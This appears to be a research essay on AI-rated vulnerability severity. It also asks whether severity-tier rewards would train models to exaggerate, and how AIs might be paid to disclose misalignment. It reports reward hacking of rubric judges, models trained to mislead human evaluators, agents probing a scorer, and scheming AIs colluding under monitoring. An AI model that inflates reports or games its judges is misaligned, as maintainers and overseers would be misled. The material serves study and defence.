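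The choice of reports probably matters more. Carlini and colleagues describe two filters that a bug had to pass before a person saw it. A second copy of the model read each report and judged whether the bug was "real and interesting", which removed minor problems. Anthropic then sent only the most severe bugs to the contractors. The bugs described in April were also mainly memory errors, which Anthropic's researchers know well and can confirm with automatic tools. The May review covered about nine times as many findings and may have included more doubtful cases.

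In its April post, Anthropic used the 198 reviews to suggest that, if the agreement held, it had found over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more high-severity ones. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected to extrapolating so far from so few reviews. The agreement was lower in May, and Anthropic applied the lower rate to all 6,202 findings to estimate that nearly 3,900 were really high or critical.

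### The November comparison

On a public dashboard dated 2 November, Anthropic (2026) compares Claude's first rating with the outside firm's rating for 1,868 findings from Mythos Preview and other Claude models.

| Claude's tier | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low | Same tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 | 56% |
| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 | 96% |
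| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 | 91% |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 | 79% |

Overall agreement was almost the same as in April, at 88% exact and 98% within one tier. When the ratings differed, Claude's was higher 169 times and lower 56 times. Most of the overrating was among critical findings, where firms lowered 110 of Claude's 302 to high. Of the 1,430 findings that Claude rated high or critical, only 57 (4%) fell to medium or low, compared with 31% in May.

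The model can't have improved as much as this suggests. By May, reviewers had downgraded 493 real findings to below high, so most of those must be missing from the November table. The table covers only firm-reviewed findings on Anthropic's disclosure ledger, which lists flaws the company has reported to maintainers or plans to report. Anthropic prioritizes reporting high and critical flaws, so a downgraded finding is less likely to appear there. The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, more than three times the number in the table.

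The May figure is therefore better evidence of how often reviewers uphold the model's high ratings. Still, the November agreement looks high compared with the survey by Wunder and colleagues, in which participants who rated the same flaw twice chose the same tier only 57% of the time, though those flaws were unusually contentious. Anthropic's reviewers were also checking an existing report, and if they could see Claude's tier before choosing their own, that would have raised the agreement.

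### What happens when people check only the top ratings

Some of the 31% would appear even if the model had no tendency to overrate severity. Suppose a scanner finds 1,000 real flaws, of which 200 deserve a high or critical rating and 800 a lower one. It puts 90% of each group in the correct category.

| True severity | Rated high or critical | Rated lower | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High or critical | 180 | 20 | 200 |
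| Lower | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

If reviewers check only the 260 findings in the first column, they will lower 80 of them, or 31%, and miss the 20 serious flaws that the scanner rated too low. Any rater who makes mistakes will seem to exaggerate when checked this way, since a finding in the top group can only stay there or move down.

The numbers in this example are invented but close to the actual figures. The scanner rates 26% of its findings high or critical, and Mythos Preview rated 27% of its findings that way. In both cases, reviewers lower the ratings of 31% of those findings that are real. A model that errs equally often in both directions could therefore have produced the May result. A model that never underrates anything could have produced it too, because reviewers would still lower 80 of 260 ratings if the 20 missed flaws really were minor.

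Checking all 1,000 findings would separate these possibilities, but counting the errors could still mislead. Reviewers would find 80 flaws rated too high and 20 rated too low, because there were four times as many lower-severity flaws to get wrong. Comparing error rates is fairer, since the scanner overrated 10% of the lower-severity flaws (80 of 800) and underrated 10% of the serious ones (20 of 200). A model that tended to exaggerate would overrate lower-severity flaws at a higher rate than it underrated serious ones.

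A fair test would pick findings at random from every tier the model assigned, including low. Reviewers can check a different share of each tier as long as they know the shares. In the example, they could check all 260 top findings and a random tenth of the other 740. They would expect to find about two underrated flaws in that tenth and count each as ten, giving an estimate of 20.

The reviewers should also choose a tier before they see the model's, and at least two should rate each finding independently. Otherwise, the reviewers' mistakes would be counted as the model's. If the model's ratings were perfect and a reviewer rated one serious flaw in ten too low, the model would appear to have overrated 10% of the serious flaws.

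Anthropic's early reviews differed greatly from this design. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* reported that outside firms had reviewed 1,900 findings by 22 May. Reviewers had by then examined 1,752 findings rated high or critical, so at most about 150 of the 1,900 reviews could have covered the 16,817 findings that the model had rated medium or low.

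Of the 438 findings in the November table that Claude rated medium or low, firms raised 38 to high or critical, so Claude does underrate some serious flaws. It is unclear how often, because the ledger favours serious flaws, and one that Claude underrated is more likely to appear there than a minor flaw it rated correctly.

### Two scans of curl

The curl project received two of these AI scans in 2026, after it had stopped paying bounties. The first used Mythos Preview and arrived on 6 May. Its report listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities", which amused Stenberg because only the AI had confirmed them. He wrote in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that the model found only one low-severity problem.

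After several hours of work, the curl team accepted one of the five reported vulnerabilities, which it rated low severity, and judged another to be an ordinary bug. The other three were false positives, because they described shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentions. Only the ordinary bug is a clear case of severity inflation. The scan report also described bugs that it did not call vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found hardly any false positives among the roughly twenty bugs in all. The model was better at finding bugs in curl than at identifying which ones threatened security.

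Five findings are too few to estimate an error rate, but the second scan produced more. Curl joined Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that searches important open-source code for vulnerabilities, and on 5 November it received an email disclosing 45. Stenberg gives the team's first verdicts in *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

| curl's verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, rated low | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
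| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The wrong one had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

The scanner rated none of these findings as serious. It rated 44 low and one medium, which curl lowered to low. If an ordinary bug counts as one step below a low vulnerability, the scanner rated four of the 41 real problems correctly and the other 37 one step too high. Measured by agreement within one tier, it would score 100% on the real problems. But that one step determines whether the project's maintainers have to write a security advisory and register a CVE.

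Checking only the top findings doesn't easily explain this result. The same email listed 23 problems as ordinary bugs, and curl hadn't yet analysed them when Stenberg wrote. If all 23 are ordinary bugs, the scanner had labelled 36 of 59 ordinary bugs (61%) as vulnerabilities. If some of the 23 are vulnerabilities, there were fewer ordinary bugs and the share it overrated is even higher. The calculation leaves out any bugs that the scanner noticed but didn't report.

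It also depends on curl's rising threshold for a low rating, since the team might have accepted some of the 36 a year earlier. Stenberg thought the reports were high quality but "way too eager" to call problems vulnerabilities. He noted that ordinary bugs made up 80% of this batch, compared with about 43% of the vulnerability reports curl received earlier in the year. The higher threshold probably accounts for part of that difference, but he doesn't estimate how much.

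Anthropic also used OSS Scanner to find a much worse flaw in curl. It could let a malicious server run code on the machine of someone uploading a file. The curl team rated it high rather than critical because an attack would need several unlikely conditions, including an upload of roughly the right size and a particular pattern of memory use. Since a scanner that overrates severity can still find serious flaws, maintainers can't deal with the overrating by ignoring its reports.

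### When the model lacks context

Anthropic explains the outside firms' lower ratings by saying that maintainers often have their own severity rules, which the firms take into account but Claude can't see when it rates a flaw. On this view, Claude's rating may be sensible in general but wrong for a particular project. Under the policy in its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's view when the two disagree about severity.

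The curl results fit this explanation only partly. A scanner could hardly predict where a team would draw a line that the team was still moving. But the shortcomings behind the three false positives in the Mythos scan were already documented, so the scan either didn't check the documentation or gave it too little weight.

Outsiders can't check the explanation in detail. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, pointed out that the ledger gave tiers without the CVSS answers behind them. He argued in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that without those answers, nobody can tell what drove Claude's ratings up or whether Claude and the firms used the same method. The security writer Bruce Schneier complained more broadly in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that something about the data seemed "fishy", and he criticised Anthropic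 for withholding details. Anthropic says it holds them back to protect users until maintainers have fixed the flaws.

OpenAI has tried to supply the missing context with Codex Security, a tool it released as a preview in March 2026. The tool first writes a threat model for each project, describing what the software does, what it trusts and where it is most exposed. Users can edit the threat model, and if they change the severity of a finding, the tool can use the correction to adjust the threat model for later scans.

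OpenAI says that it reduced the rate of findings with over-reported severity by more than 90% during the tool's private trial, but it doesn't give the starting rate. The new rate would be below 5% if the tool had at first overrated half of its findings, and below 1% if it had overrated one in ten. OpenAI also doesn't say who decided that a rating was too high.

It also gives no figure for underrating. A tool can reduce overrating by giving everything a lower tier, and users who are tired of alerts may teach it to do so. In the 30 days before the release, Codex Security scanned more than 1.2 million code changes and reported 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings. Those totals can't show whether the ratings were correct.

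### Models reading bounty reports

Academic studies avoid some of these problems by testing models on flaws with published ratings. In *Narratives Mislead*, Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) gave eight models 240 reports from the bounty platform huntr. The vendor and the reporter had agreed on a CVSS rating for each report. The researchers chose reports to match the platform's mix of severity tiers, rather than checking only the findings that a model had rated highest.

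The models did poorly. Across four styles of prompt, the best result put 49.6% of reports in the correct severity tier, while answering "medium" every time would have been right for 39.2%. Under every prompt, each model rated at least 45% of the reports too high, and in the worst case 91%.

A model that was usually wrong could overrate 45% of reports and underrate just as many, so the 45% figure doesn't prove a tendency to exaggerate. At least one combination of model and prompt underrated 47.9% of reports, so its errors must have been close to balanced. The results by tier are more revealing. When the prompt included a worked example, no model correctly rated more than one of the 25 low-severity reports, and seven of the eight models put too many reports in the high tier. Results varied for the critical tier, where one small model put only 2 reports when there were 43.

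A simpler program that scored reports by counting words also failed to spot critical flaws, but it put most of them in the medium tier. Feng and colleagues conclude that the upward drift comes from the language models and trace it to three mistakes:

- **Treating possible damage as proven.** One flaw let an attacker overwrite files, and the reporter mentioned that this could be used to plant a login key. The agreed rating gave no loss of confidentiality, but every model that returned a usable answer rated the loss high.
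- **Confusing large damage with a change of scope.** The official CVSS instructions describe a flaw in Microsoft Word that lets an attacker compromise all of a computer's system files, and they mark the scope as unchanged. All the models in the study said it had changed.
- **Assuming the worst when information is missing.** Models often remarked that a report was incomplete and then chose a more severe answer.

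The first mistake may come from the bounty hunters who wrote the reports. The models weren't paid, but the hunters have a reason to write that a flaw "could lead to" something worse, and a model that takes such phrases literally repeats their exaggeration. This is a problem for any programme that uses a model to judge reports, but it can't explain why a model overrates a flaw that it found itself.

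The third mistake is sometimes correct practice. Under the official CVSS guide, raters should assume a reasonable worst case for library code, because a library's developers can't know how other programs will use it. Much of the open-source software Anthropic scans is libraries, so a careful rater might score their flaws high for this reason alone.

The eight models were old by late 2026, and the researchers identified the three mistakes by studying only four reports in depth. A newer model gave the right answer about Word, but it may have memorized the example from the official instructions.

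### Habits learned from other ratings

Missing context doesn't easily explain the Word example, because the question contained everything needed to answer it. Experienced human raters split about 60–40 on scope, while all eight models made the same mistake, which looks more like a shared tendency than random error.

Models share many other errors. Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2025), in *From Description to Score*, asked six models to answer the eight CVSS questions for more than 31,000 published flaws. The best, GPT-5, got 79% of the answers right, compared with 57% for always choosing the most common answer. All six models misjudged damage to availability for the same 28.7% of flaws. Combining their answers raised average accuracy by only one percentage point over GPT-5 alone, so a programme would gain little by using several models instead of one.

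When the models were wrong, they often chose the most common answer in the catalogue, which for several questions is also the more severe one. For example, most published flaws can be attacked over a network, and several models chose "network" for flaws that needed local access. They also tended to say that no victim had to take part when one did. For scope, the most common answer, "unchanged", is the milder one, so the same tendency lowered severity. Jafarikhah and colleagues also blame short descriptions that leave out the conditions for an attack, so the models probably fall back on the most common answer when they lack a fact.

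Some of those published ratings are too high, such as the 9.8 that NVD first gave curl's retry bug. A model that learned from such entries might copy NVD's habit of assuming the worst, even if nobody rewarded it for exaggerating. None of these studies tests this.

A model's instructions could have a similar effect. The prompt that Anthropic used with Mythos Preview amounted to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program." A model that finds only an ordinary bug may call it a vulnerability because the user asked for one. Researchers could easily test this by asking for "any bugs" instead and seeing whether the ratings fall.

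Some severity errors come from miscalculating the rating rather than misjudging the flaw. *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2026) describes a model asked to answer the CVSS questions and give a score and a severity tier. Without extra training, its score matched its own answers for only 3.4% of flaws, and its tier matched its score for only 37%. Calculating the tier from the model's answers, instead of using the tier it gave, raised accuracy from 20.8% to 43.5%. A programme that accepts AI reports can avoid these errors by asking only for the answers and calculating the tier itself.

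A test to separate habit from missing context would need to give a model the same flaw twice, once with the project's severity rules and once without. Feng and colleagues ran a related test on four reports with two newer models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5. They had another model rewrite each report to separate what the reporter had demonstrated from what the reporter had only claimed.

One report was about a website that let users change an account's email address without entering a password. Opus 5.5 scored the flaw 6.1 when it read the original report, reasoning that an attacker could change the address, reset the password and take over the account, although the reporter had never claimed this. It scored the same flaw 4.2 when it read the rewritten version. The published scores were even further apart, at 8.1 on huntr and 3.5 from NVD, so both of the model's scores were lower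 than huntr's and higher than NVD's.

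## Would an AI rewarded by severity tier learn to exaggerate?

The wording of a report can change the tier a model gives it, even when nobody gains from a higher one. Feng and colleagues found that the rewriting that lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score for the email report also lowered the scores of two other reports. One fell from 9.1 to 7.5 and the other from 9.8 to 7.8, so both went from critical to high. At GitLab's 2019 rates, that drop would halve the bounty.

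If a developer scored an AI reporter's work by severity tier, and the judge responded to wording in this way, training would probably favour the wording that got 9.1 and 9.8. A brief search found no experiment that tests this directly. The reasons to expect it come from how training works and from experiments with other kinds of reward.

### How training would reinforce inflated wording

Suppose an AI reporter has found a flaw that is really medium, and the payout rubric gives 3 points for a medium finding and 10 for a high one, as Code4rena's does. Reinforcement learning would then go through four steps:

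1. The model writes several reports on the flaw. They differ because it chooses its words partly at random.
2. The judge puts each report in a tier, and the rubric turns the tier into a score.
3. The training program subtracts the average score from each report's score.
4. It adjusts the model so that the wording of above-average reports becomes more likely and the wording of below-average reports becomes less likely.

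The program repeats this over thousands of flaws. In a common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the average comes from the reports on the same flaw. To train a model to rate vulnerabilities, *VulStamp* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead used a running average that combined 70% of the old average with 30% of the latest batch's.

Suppose the model writes ten reports on the medium flaw. Five describe it plainly and five inflate it, and the judge accepts one of the inflated reports as high severity. The average score is 3.7.

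| Reports | Score each | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|
| Five plain reports, rated medium | 3 | −0.7 |
| Four inflated reports, corrected to medium | 3 | −0.7 |
| One inflated report, accepted as high | 10 | +6.3 |

The plain reports were accurate and the judge rated them correctly, but training makes them less likely because they scored below average. Training also makes the four failed inflated reports less likely, but the one that succeeded outweighs them, so inflated wording gains 3.5 points overall and plain wording loses 3.5.

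Suppose that, over many batches, the judge rates 20% of inflated reports as high, gives 5% no points because they are clearly exaggerated, and corrects the other 75% to medium. An inflated report then earns an average of 0.20 × 10 + 0.05 × 0 + 0.75 × 3 = 4.25 points, while a plain one always earns 3.

The adjustment depends only on the words and their scores, so it could produce a model that still recognises a medium flaw but reports it as high, or one that now misjudges medium flaws as high. The reward favours neither, because both would earn the same score.

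### When the habit grows and when it stops

Let π be the chance that the model writes an inflated report instead of a plain one. Training changes π by adjusting a number θ, which can take any value, where π = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)). The model's average score is

J = 4.25π + 3(1 − π)

A small change in θ changes π by π(1 − π) times as much. The slope of the average score, called the gradient, is therefore

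dJ/dθ = π(1 − π) × (4.25 − 3)

In general, the gradient is π(1 − π) times the difference in average reward between the two styles. Training moves θ in the direction that raises the score, so the model inflates more often as long as inflated reports earn more. The gradient is only 0.06 when π is 5% and peaks at 0.31 when π is 50%. If each update moves θ by a tenth of the gradient, the model takes about 200 updates to go from inflating 5% of its reports to inflating 50%, and another 200 to reach 95%.

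A model that initially inflates severity 1% of the time needs about 865 updates to reach 50%. If a model never inflates, training has no inflated ratings to reinforce. Models that already overrate flaws without being rewarded for it would need fewer updates.

Many developers also deduct more points the further a model drifts from its starting behaviour. If β is the weight of that deduction, the odds of an inflated report settle at the starting odds multiplied by e^(1.25/β). A model that starts by inflating 5% of its reports would end up inflating 16% if β is 1 and 89% if β is 0.25.

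Inflating severity stops raising the average reward when the judge gives zero to enough inflated reports. If the judge still upgrades 20% of them and gives zero to a share z, an inflated report earns 4.4 − 3z on average. This falls to 3, the score for an honest report, when z is about 47%, so the judge would have to give zero to more than half of the inflated reports it doesn't upgrade. A developer can also use negative scores, but if the judge catches only 5% of inflated reports, each one caught would have to score −25 to cancel the gain.

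By the same calculation, if the judge gives no reward to 5% of inflated reports, it must upgrade no more than about 2.1% of them, or inflation will raise the average reward. The same break-even rule applies to a human reporter who is certain the flaw is medium. A person may refuse to exaggerate even when it pays, but training keeps reinforcing the wording that earns more reward unless something else in the reward counteracts this.

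### Promises and instructions

A model can learn in training to exaggerate without intending to, but a model already in use would have to choose to exaggerate for a promised payment. An operator who keeps the bounty can ask for the highest tier the model can justify, or get the same result by generating several drafts and submitting the most alarming one. If the model inflates 5% of its drafts, a set of ten will contain at least one inflated draft about 40% of the time.

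Exaggeration caused by training, a promised payment or an instruction should leave different evidence. A trained habit would persist even when nobody offers payment and the operator asks for accuracy. Exaggeration for a promised payment should grow or shrink with the offer, and exaggeration on instruction should stop when the operator removes the instruction. That last test fails if the operator later fine-tunes the model on its best-paid reports, because selecting reports by payment then becomes part of its training.

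### Models trained to win people over

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested this kind of selection on persuasion. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write competing messages about real products, political candidates and news stories. Another model played 20 personas who chose between the messages, and the researchers fine-tuned each model on the messages that most personas preferred. In a second version, they also trained each model to predict the personas' comments.

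The table shows the share of messages that a checking model flagged as false or misleading.

| Message | Model | Before training | Trained on winners | Trained on winners and comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitch | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Sales pitch | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Campaign message | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| Campaign message | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
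| Social media post | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Social media post | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is Qwen's increase from 1.66% to 4.79%. Most of the other changes were small. Qwen's rate of misleading sales pitches, for example, rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, or from about 9 to about 15 out of 1,024.

It is also unclear how much the falsehoods helped. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but beat the untrained model's by less than one percentage point, while Llama's social media posts won more often and contained less disinformation. Still, most of the rates rose even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. One pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone.

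The simulated customers couldn't inspect the product, and false claims carried no penalty. A severity judge can check more, and a payout rubric uses fixed tiers instead of comparing two messages. But an operator could apply the same selection method to bounty reports by pairing an inflated report with a plain one and keeping whichever earned more. With the rates in the medium-flaw example, the inflated report would win 20% of the pairs, lose 5% and tie the rest. Since this method ignores how much more the winning report earned, it would stop favoring inflation once the judge gave nothing to 20% of inflated reports, instead of 47%.

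Checking doesn't always protect the judge either. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, using scores designed to imitate human approval. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer, ten students had ten minutes to judge each program, and both groups were paid more for judging correctly.

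The models hardly improved at either task, but their mistakes became more convincing. In one version of the question task, evaluators accepted 41% of wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards. For incorrect programs, the share accepted rose from 30% to 48%. The trained models fabricated better evidence for wrong answers and wrote tangled programs that passed the evaluators' quick tests. One such program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set.

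These evaluators gave yes-or-no verdicts rather than severity tiers, but a triager with a few minutes for each report is in a similar position to theirs. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector based on a method that had caught deliberately planted deception almost perfectly, but the detector did little better than chance on their models. A tool built to catch intentional deception might therefore miss severity inflation that training produced by accident.

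### Models trained on rubrics

Developers already train models by having a judging model score each answer against a written rubric. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave such a judge a known weakness so they could see when a model exploited it. In their training environment, CHERRL, an answer earned a bonus of 0.5 on top of its ordinary score if it had a chosen feature, such as particular words, a fixed format, a blessing or self-praise.

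They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on instruction-following tasks and health questions. It learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight combinations of task and feature. In those runs the total score kept rising while the ordinary score levelled off or fell.

Self-praise is the feature most like severity inflation, because the bonus rewards a claim about the value of the work. Training the model on health questions with this bonus lowered its score on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, from 42.8 to 36.1. The same training without a bonus raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4.

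The model took more than 450 training steps to start exploiting self-praise. In the first 60 steps, self-praise appeared more often in poor answers than in good ones, so using it tended to lower the ordinary score. The model started exploiting features that were about as common in good answers as in poor ones much sooner, between steps 68 and 116. Honest reports probably use more alarming language for severe flaws, so a model rewarded by severity tier might learn to exploit such language early. Six runs offer only weak support for that prediction.

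The size of the bonus mattered less than the simple gradient suggests. Wang and colleagues tried CHERRL bonuses of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0, and once the model had found a feature, its use of that feature spread at almost the same speed with all three. GRPO normally divides the scores in each group by their standard deviation, which may cancel much of the difference between bonuses. If so, narrowing the gap between the medium and high rewards would slow inflation less than expected, though it would still lower the share of reports the judge has to score as zero.

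CHERRL's bonus was also more consistent than a judge's mistakes would be, because the model got it whenever the judge detected the feature. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied the mistakes judges make without such a bonus. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, another small model, on medical and science questions using either a weak or a strong judge. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three frontier models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on 92% of both.

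At regular intervals, the researchers looked at the criteria the judge had just begun to credit. The table shows the share of these criteria that all three panel members rejected.

| Judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak judge, most of the new credit was undeserved by the panel's standard. The same thing happened when the researchers trained models two and four times as large on the medical questions. About a third of the wrong credits came from judges treating something as stated when the answer only implied it or left it out. A severity judge makes a similar mistake when it treats "could lead to" as proof of damage.

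Even a strong judge couldn't make up for gaps in the rubric. After medical training with the strong judge, panel members preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and much longer.

Mahmoud and colleagues point out that about 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, while little penalised errors. A payout rubric that rewards every stated impact but deducts nothing for unsupported ones would have the same gap. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a similar problem on medical and science questions and reduces it by scoring each training step on a random part of the rubric.

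None of these experiments involved vulnerability reports or severity tiers, and they used models far less capable than the best of 2026. A more capable system may be able to look for a judge's weaknesses deliberately instead of finding them by chance. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had tried to learn how its scorer worked.

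### Why the effect might not appear

Verified proof could remove most of the reward for inflated wording. Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards for correct answers instead of answers people would approve of. Those models became more accurate, and their mistakes misled evaluators far less often. Having a judge run the proof of concept is closer to this kind of training than having a judge only read the report.

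But the proof has to cover the whole claim. In the programming task, the approval score checked only the two simplest tests, and the models learned to satisfy that kind of check. The report's wording could still affect a tier that depends on facts the proof of concept doesn't show, such as how many installations are exposed.

A strong judge may also prevent the habit from growing, as it did in the rubric experiment. But even GPT-5 credited about 4% of criteria that a majority of the panel rejected. If a severity judge wrongly upgraded 4% of inflated medium reports and gave no reward to 5%, inflation would still raise the average reward. A judge's error rate on medical criteria may not carry over to severity tiers, so a developer would have to measure it.

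Developers also train models to be honest, which could counteract the tier reward. In the medium-flaw example, an honesty penalty would stop inflation if it averaged more than 1.25 points per inflated report. If the honesty judge caught only one inflated report in five, it would have to deduct more than 6.25 points for each one it caught. El and Zou's instruction to be truthful didn't prevent false claims, but an instruction may be weaker than training. None of the experiments above combined its reward with separate honesty training, so they can't show how the two would balance.

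Finally, a tier reward gives the model a legitimate way to earn more, which is to look for worse flaws. If the model can find serious flaws, training may mainly improve its searching, much as Google's higher awards drew people towards more important systems. But changing a report's wording is probably easier. In the CHERRL experiments, Qwen3-4B could produce self-praise on request 95% of the time but the required format only 66% of the time, and the format habit spread more slowly. Similarly, a model that can already write a frightening impact statement has little new to learn in order to exaggerate.

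### A direct test

Some researchers have used reinforcement learning on vulnerability reports, but they rewarded models for being right. *From SFT to RL* (2026) describes using GRPO to train models to detect vulnerabilities, rewarding correct detection and sound reasoning. Shen and colleagues gave larger rewards for more severe classes, but they made the penalty for a wrong rating as large as the reward for a right one, so a model would not benefit from calling every flaw critical.

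A direct test would need flaws whose severity can be judged without the reporter's account. Researchers could plant flaws in software they control, record the conditions and effects of each, and have at least two experts independently choose a tier. Every AI model would receive the same flaws and evidence, then write a report and claim a tier for each flaw. This would separate exaggeration from skill at finding serious flaws.

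The researchers would train copies of one model under different rewards:

| Reward for a valid report | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| The same amount for every tier | How far claims drift without tier pay |
| 3 for medium and 10 for high, as rated by a judging model | Whether tier pay with a fallible judge causes inflation |
| 3 for medium and 10 for high, by the experts' tier | Whether inflation disappears when wording can't change the pay |
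| The judging model's tier, but only if the proof of concept supports it | How much verified proof helps |

The main measure would be the share of medium flaws that each model claims as high, alongside the share of high flaws it claims as medium. A model that had become less accurate would make both errors more often, while one that had learned to inflate would overrate medium flaws more often and underrate high flaws less often. The researchers would need about 290 medium flaws for each reward to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30% in the share claimed as high. They would also need several training runs per reward, because a single run can drift by chance. Mahmoud and colleagues had the resources for only one run per configuration.

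As in CHERRL, the researchers should record the judge's score and the true score separately throughout training. Inflation would appear as a growing gap between the two, which researchers might miss if they read reports one at a time. Wang and colleagues tested monitors that examined each CHERRL training step in isolation, and these missed three of the six runs in which the model exploited the judge. An AI agent that compared early answers with later ones found all six.

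After training, the researchers could ask each model to rate new flaws as accurately as it can, with no reward for the answer. If a model rates a flaw medium here but high in a rewarded report, training has changed its reporting but not its judgement. If it rates the flaw high both times, it may have come to misjudge the flaw, or the habit of exaggerating may have spread to unrewarded answers. The researchers could separate these explanations by asking about the facts behind the rating, such as whether the attacker needs an account.

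Researchers could run a version of the same test on the untrained model, which would take less compute. They would promise some copies equal payment for every tier, promise others more for higher tiers, and tell a third group to claim the highest tier they could defend. Without training, any difference between the groups would have to come from the offer or the instruction.

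## How could an AI be paid for reporting reward hacks without rewarding exaggeration?

Some researchers have proposed paying AI systems for disclosures that a developer can check. *Making deals with early schemers*, published in 2025 by the AI safety group Redwood Research, made a detailed case for this. It describes a model that has secretly acquired aims its developers never intended. The model is too weak to seize control, but it may know things that would help its developers guard against a more capable successor. Redwood proposes offering the model a reward for revealing them.

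### What the proposals would pay for

Under Redwood's plan, the developer would donate to a foundation that spends the money on anything harmless the AI chooses. A model could earn a donation by demonstrating its own misalignment (its unintended aims), for example by showing that it can reason covertly. It could also earn one by revealing security flaws, or the secret signals that let a model get away with misconduct when another copy is monitoring it. The AI could spend part of the money once the developer had validated its help, but Redwood expects most of the money to stay in escrow until there are far better tools for checking whether the model kept its side of the deal.

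Reward hacks aren't on Redwood's list, but they would suit the plan because a judge can reproduce them. Redwood doesn't propose severity tiers. It warns that an AI negotiating a deal has a reason to misrepresent what it knows, and it suggests paying only AIs that really are scheming, meaning strategically pursuing hidden aims. A well-behaved model that wanted the money would then have a reason to pretend to be scheming.

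A commenter on the forum version of *Making deals with early schemers* suggested paying something for an admission and more for compelling evidence. This two-tier payout rubric would reward persuasive writing if "compelling" meant whatever convinced the reader. A later reply, *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, focuses more on how soon the developer can check what it bought. A developer can probably verify evidence of misalignment at once, but may need years to verify the quality of research or a promise not to seize power. The reply therefore favours deals that both sides can complete soon. It also warns that an AI could reveal one thing and hold back another for later use.

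Finlinson and West (2025), in *Making deals with AIs*, tried a small version with real money. They offered to divide $100 among models that reported their own misalignment, in proportion to how important and compelling each model's evidence was. Their prompt also asked models to explain how much damage the misalignment could cause. They ran each model five times. Only two of Google's Gemini models called themselves misaligned, in a total of six reports. The faults were minor, such as producing biased or invented content, and Finlinson and West paid the same amount for each report.

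One of these models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, pointed out that the offer encouraged it to choose and frame its faults so that they looked important. It called this a subtle form of scheming and submitted it as evidence. Claude Sonnet 4 mentioned the same incentive but answered that it wasn't misaligned. Finlinson and West got similar behaviour in trial runs where they told the models there would be no reward, so neither answer shows that the money mattered.

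*Using deals to find misalignment in current AI models*, a funding request with no results yet, proposes an experiment that could separate the effect of paying from that of asking. The researcher would offer a model a fixed sum, such as a $100 donation, for each misalignment it finds, count the verified and unique finds, and compare the total with a run that had no offer. They would also vary the sum from one cent to $10. Since every find earns the same, the model gains nothing by exaggerating severity. However, splitting one find into two would double the payment unless the uniqueness check caught it.

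### Paying for honesty alone

OpenAI has trained a model to disclose its own misconduct without tying the reward to severity. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that can follow its answer with a second output, called a confession. The confession lists what the answer should have done, assesses whether it did, and notes any doubtful judgement calls. A separate model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy, and this score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheated therefore keeps any reward it got from cheating and can get a further reward for admitting it.

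This works only because the confession reward doesn't rise with severity. Suppose a developer gave 3 points for confessing to a medium-severity hack and 10 for a high-severity one. A model could then score highest by committing a serious hack, keeping the reward for it, and earning 10 more points by confessing truthfully.

In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) expect honest confessions even from a model that can fool the judge of its answer and might fool the judge of its confession too. On a hard programming task, a model might have a 10% chance of passing the tests with a real solution and a 50% chance of fooling the scorer with a hack, so hacking has the higher expected reward. Suppose a lie in the confession would also succeed 50% of the time. Confessing honestly then has a higher expected reward than lying if the judge accepts an honest confession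 more than half the time. The judge should do so, because the model can show exactly how it cheated.

OpenAI tested this argument with a deliberately weak judge. One task asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model being trained learned to write "(12)" after sentences of other lengths. As training went on, the judge caught fewer failures in the answers. The same judge also graded the confessions, yet these became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

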